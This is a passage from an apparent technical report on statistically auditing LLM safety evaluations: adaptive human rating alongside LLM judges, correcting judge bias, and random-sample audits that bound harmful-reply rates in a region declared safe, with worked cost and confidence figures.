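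Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) prove in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* that gradually ending human rating has a statistical disadvantage, even after people have established how a judge errs. They study websites that ask people which of two replies they prefer, rank models from the answers, and use the results so far to choose the next pair of models.

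The theorem applies to a pair of models when people's preference between them is uncertain and doesn't depend on the prompt. If the chance of showing that pair to people falls towards zero, no well-behaved estimate of the win rate can have an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds. This holds even if a fixed judge can rate unlimited replies.

Suppose the chance of a human comparison in round t is 1/√t. After a million rounds, people will have compared the pair only about 2,000 times, which leaves a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points. A constant chance of 10% would give 100,000 comparisons and a standard error of 0.16 points. With the falling chance, running 16 times as many rounds halves the error, whereas a constant chance would quarter it.

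The exception is a judge that reproduces every human rating, which is impossible if people are inconsistent. A good judge can still reduce how many human ratings are needed. Sargent and colleagues give every pair a minimum chance of being rated by a human, and lower that minimum as the judge proves more accurate. In synthetic tests, this reduced costs by up to 53% without loss of precision.

Although the theorem is about win rates, its reasoning also applies to harm ratings. If an algorithm stops sending human raters replies from some region, it stops learning about the judge's bias there. A minimum rate of human review in every region would prevent this.

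### Why an average correction doesn't draw a map

PPI produces one correction for the whole pool, but mapping unsafe prompts requires the right correction for each prompt. Suppose a judge scores rude but harmless requests 0.1 too high and polite requests for fraud 0.1 too low, and the pool contains equal numbers of both. The average correction is zero, and the estimated average is right. But with h = 0.3, the corrected scores would still mislabel a rude request with f = 0.25 as unsafe and a fraud request with f = 0.35 as safe.

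Even the average correction can fail once an algorithm starts to choose the prompts. If 80% of the prompts it chooses are fraud requests, the judge's average error on the chosen prompts is −0.06 instead of zero. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this effect in preference learning, where errors that cancel out in a calibration sample may no longer do so among the comparisons an algorithm selects.

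To address this, they estimate people's preferences and the judge's bias together, and choose comparisons that can separate the two. In tests on Chatbot Arena data with 17 judges, this reduced a proxy for the loss from bad decisions by 29.1%, compared with a similar method that ignored the bias when choosing comparisons. The idea is close to CLoVER's, but their method requires the bias to follow features learned from earlier human and judge ratings.

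Applying PPI to each prompt separately would be too expensive. At f = 0.5, estimating f with a standard error of 0.1 takes 25 human ratings, each of a different reply. If a judge halves that number, a pool of 5,694 prompts still needs about 71,000 human ratings, or $356,000 at $5 each. A developer could instead apply PPI to a few dozen groups of similar prompts. That gives a trustworthy average for each group, but a group with a low average may still contain very unsafe prompts.

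### Auditing the region declared safe

Random sampling is more useful after the map is finished. A developer draws prompts at random from the region marked as safe, samples a new reply to each, and has people rate the replies. If q is the region's average rate of harmful replies, the chance of finding none in 300 is at most (1 − q)³⁰⁰. That chance is at most 5% when q is 0.99%, so finding no harmful replies gives a 95% upper confidence bound on q of about 1%. At $5 a rating, the 300 ratings cost $1,500.

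The bound depends on the random draw, not on the kernel, the noise variance or the judge, so it holds even if every assumption behind the GP is wrong. Because it is one-sided, it requires 300 clean replies instead of the 368 required by the two-sided interval that Nazeri and colleagues use.

The audit measures the rate of harmful replies, not the number of wrong labels. With h = 0.1, a prompt that draws harmful replies 5% of the time is correctly labelled safe, so finding one harmful reply doesn't prove the map is wrong. But the average rate limits how many labels can be wrong. If the average of f is at most 1%, at most 2% of the prompts can have f above 0.5, because a larger share would by itself push the average over 1%.

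| Harmful replies among 300 | Upper bound on the average rate | Most prompts that can have f above 0.5 | Most that can have f above 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 10% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 3.1% | 16% |
| 2 | 2.1% | 4.2% | 21% |
| 5 | 3.5% | 6.9% | 35% |

The human ratings that the algorithm collected while drawing the map can't serve as the audit, because it chose those prompts for being informative rather than at random. The developer must also fix the sample size in advance and report every audit. If the true rate is 1%, a single audit has a 5% chance of coming out clean, but the chance that at least one of 20 audits does is 64%. A developer who corrects the map after a bad audit needs a new random sample to check the new version.

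An audit meant to bound the failure rate in the safe region should draw its prompts at random from the whole region. Focusing on prompts with suspicious judge scores is a good way to find failures, but it loosens the bound. Suppose that a tenth of the safe region looks suspicious, and people rate 150 replies from that tenth and 150 from the rest. If all 300 are clean, the bound for the whole region is 2.4%, because most of the region has only about half as many ratings as it would under random sampling.

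A clean audit can miss a small, dangerous cluster. Suppose the safe region has 5,000 prompts, 25 of which always draw a harmful reply. A random sample of 300 prompts has about a 21% chance of missing all 25. The 1% bound is consistent with as many as 50 such prompts. Someone trying to misuse the model won't choose prompts at random, and one reliable failure may be all they need. To lower the bound to 0.1%, people would have to rate about 3,000 replies without finding any harm.

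The bound also covers only the pool, model version and settings that the developer tested. If users send some kinds of prompt more often than others, the rate in real use may be higher. The developer can allow for this by sampling prompts in proportion to how often users send them, but only for kinds of prompt that the pool contains.

Human error also weakens the bound. The upper bound rises from 1% to about 1.25% if raters independently miss a fifth of harmful replies, and to 2% if they miss half. If they consistently accept one kind of harmful reply, more ratings from the same people won't reveal it. A crowd like the one in DICES could therefore audit a region and find no harmful replies, even though an expert would judge the region unsafe.
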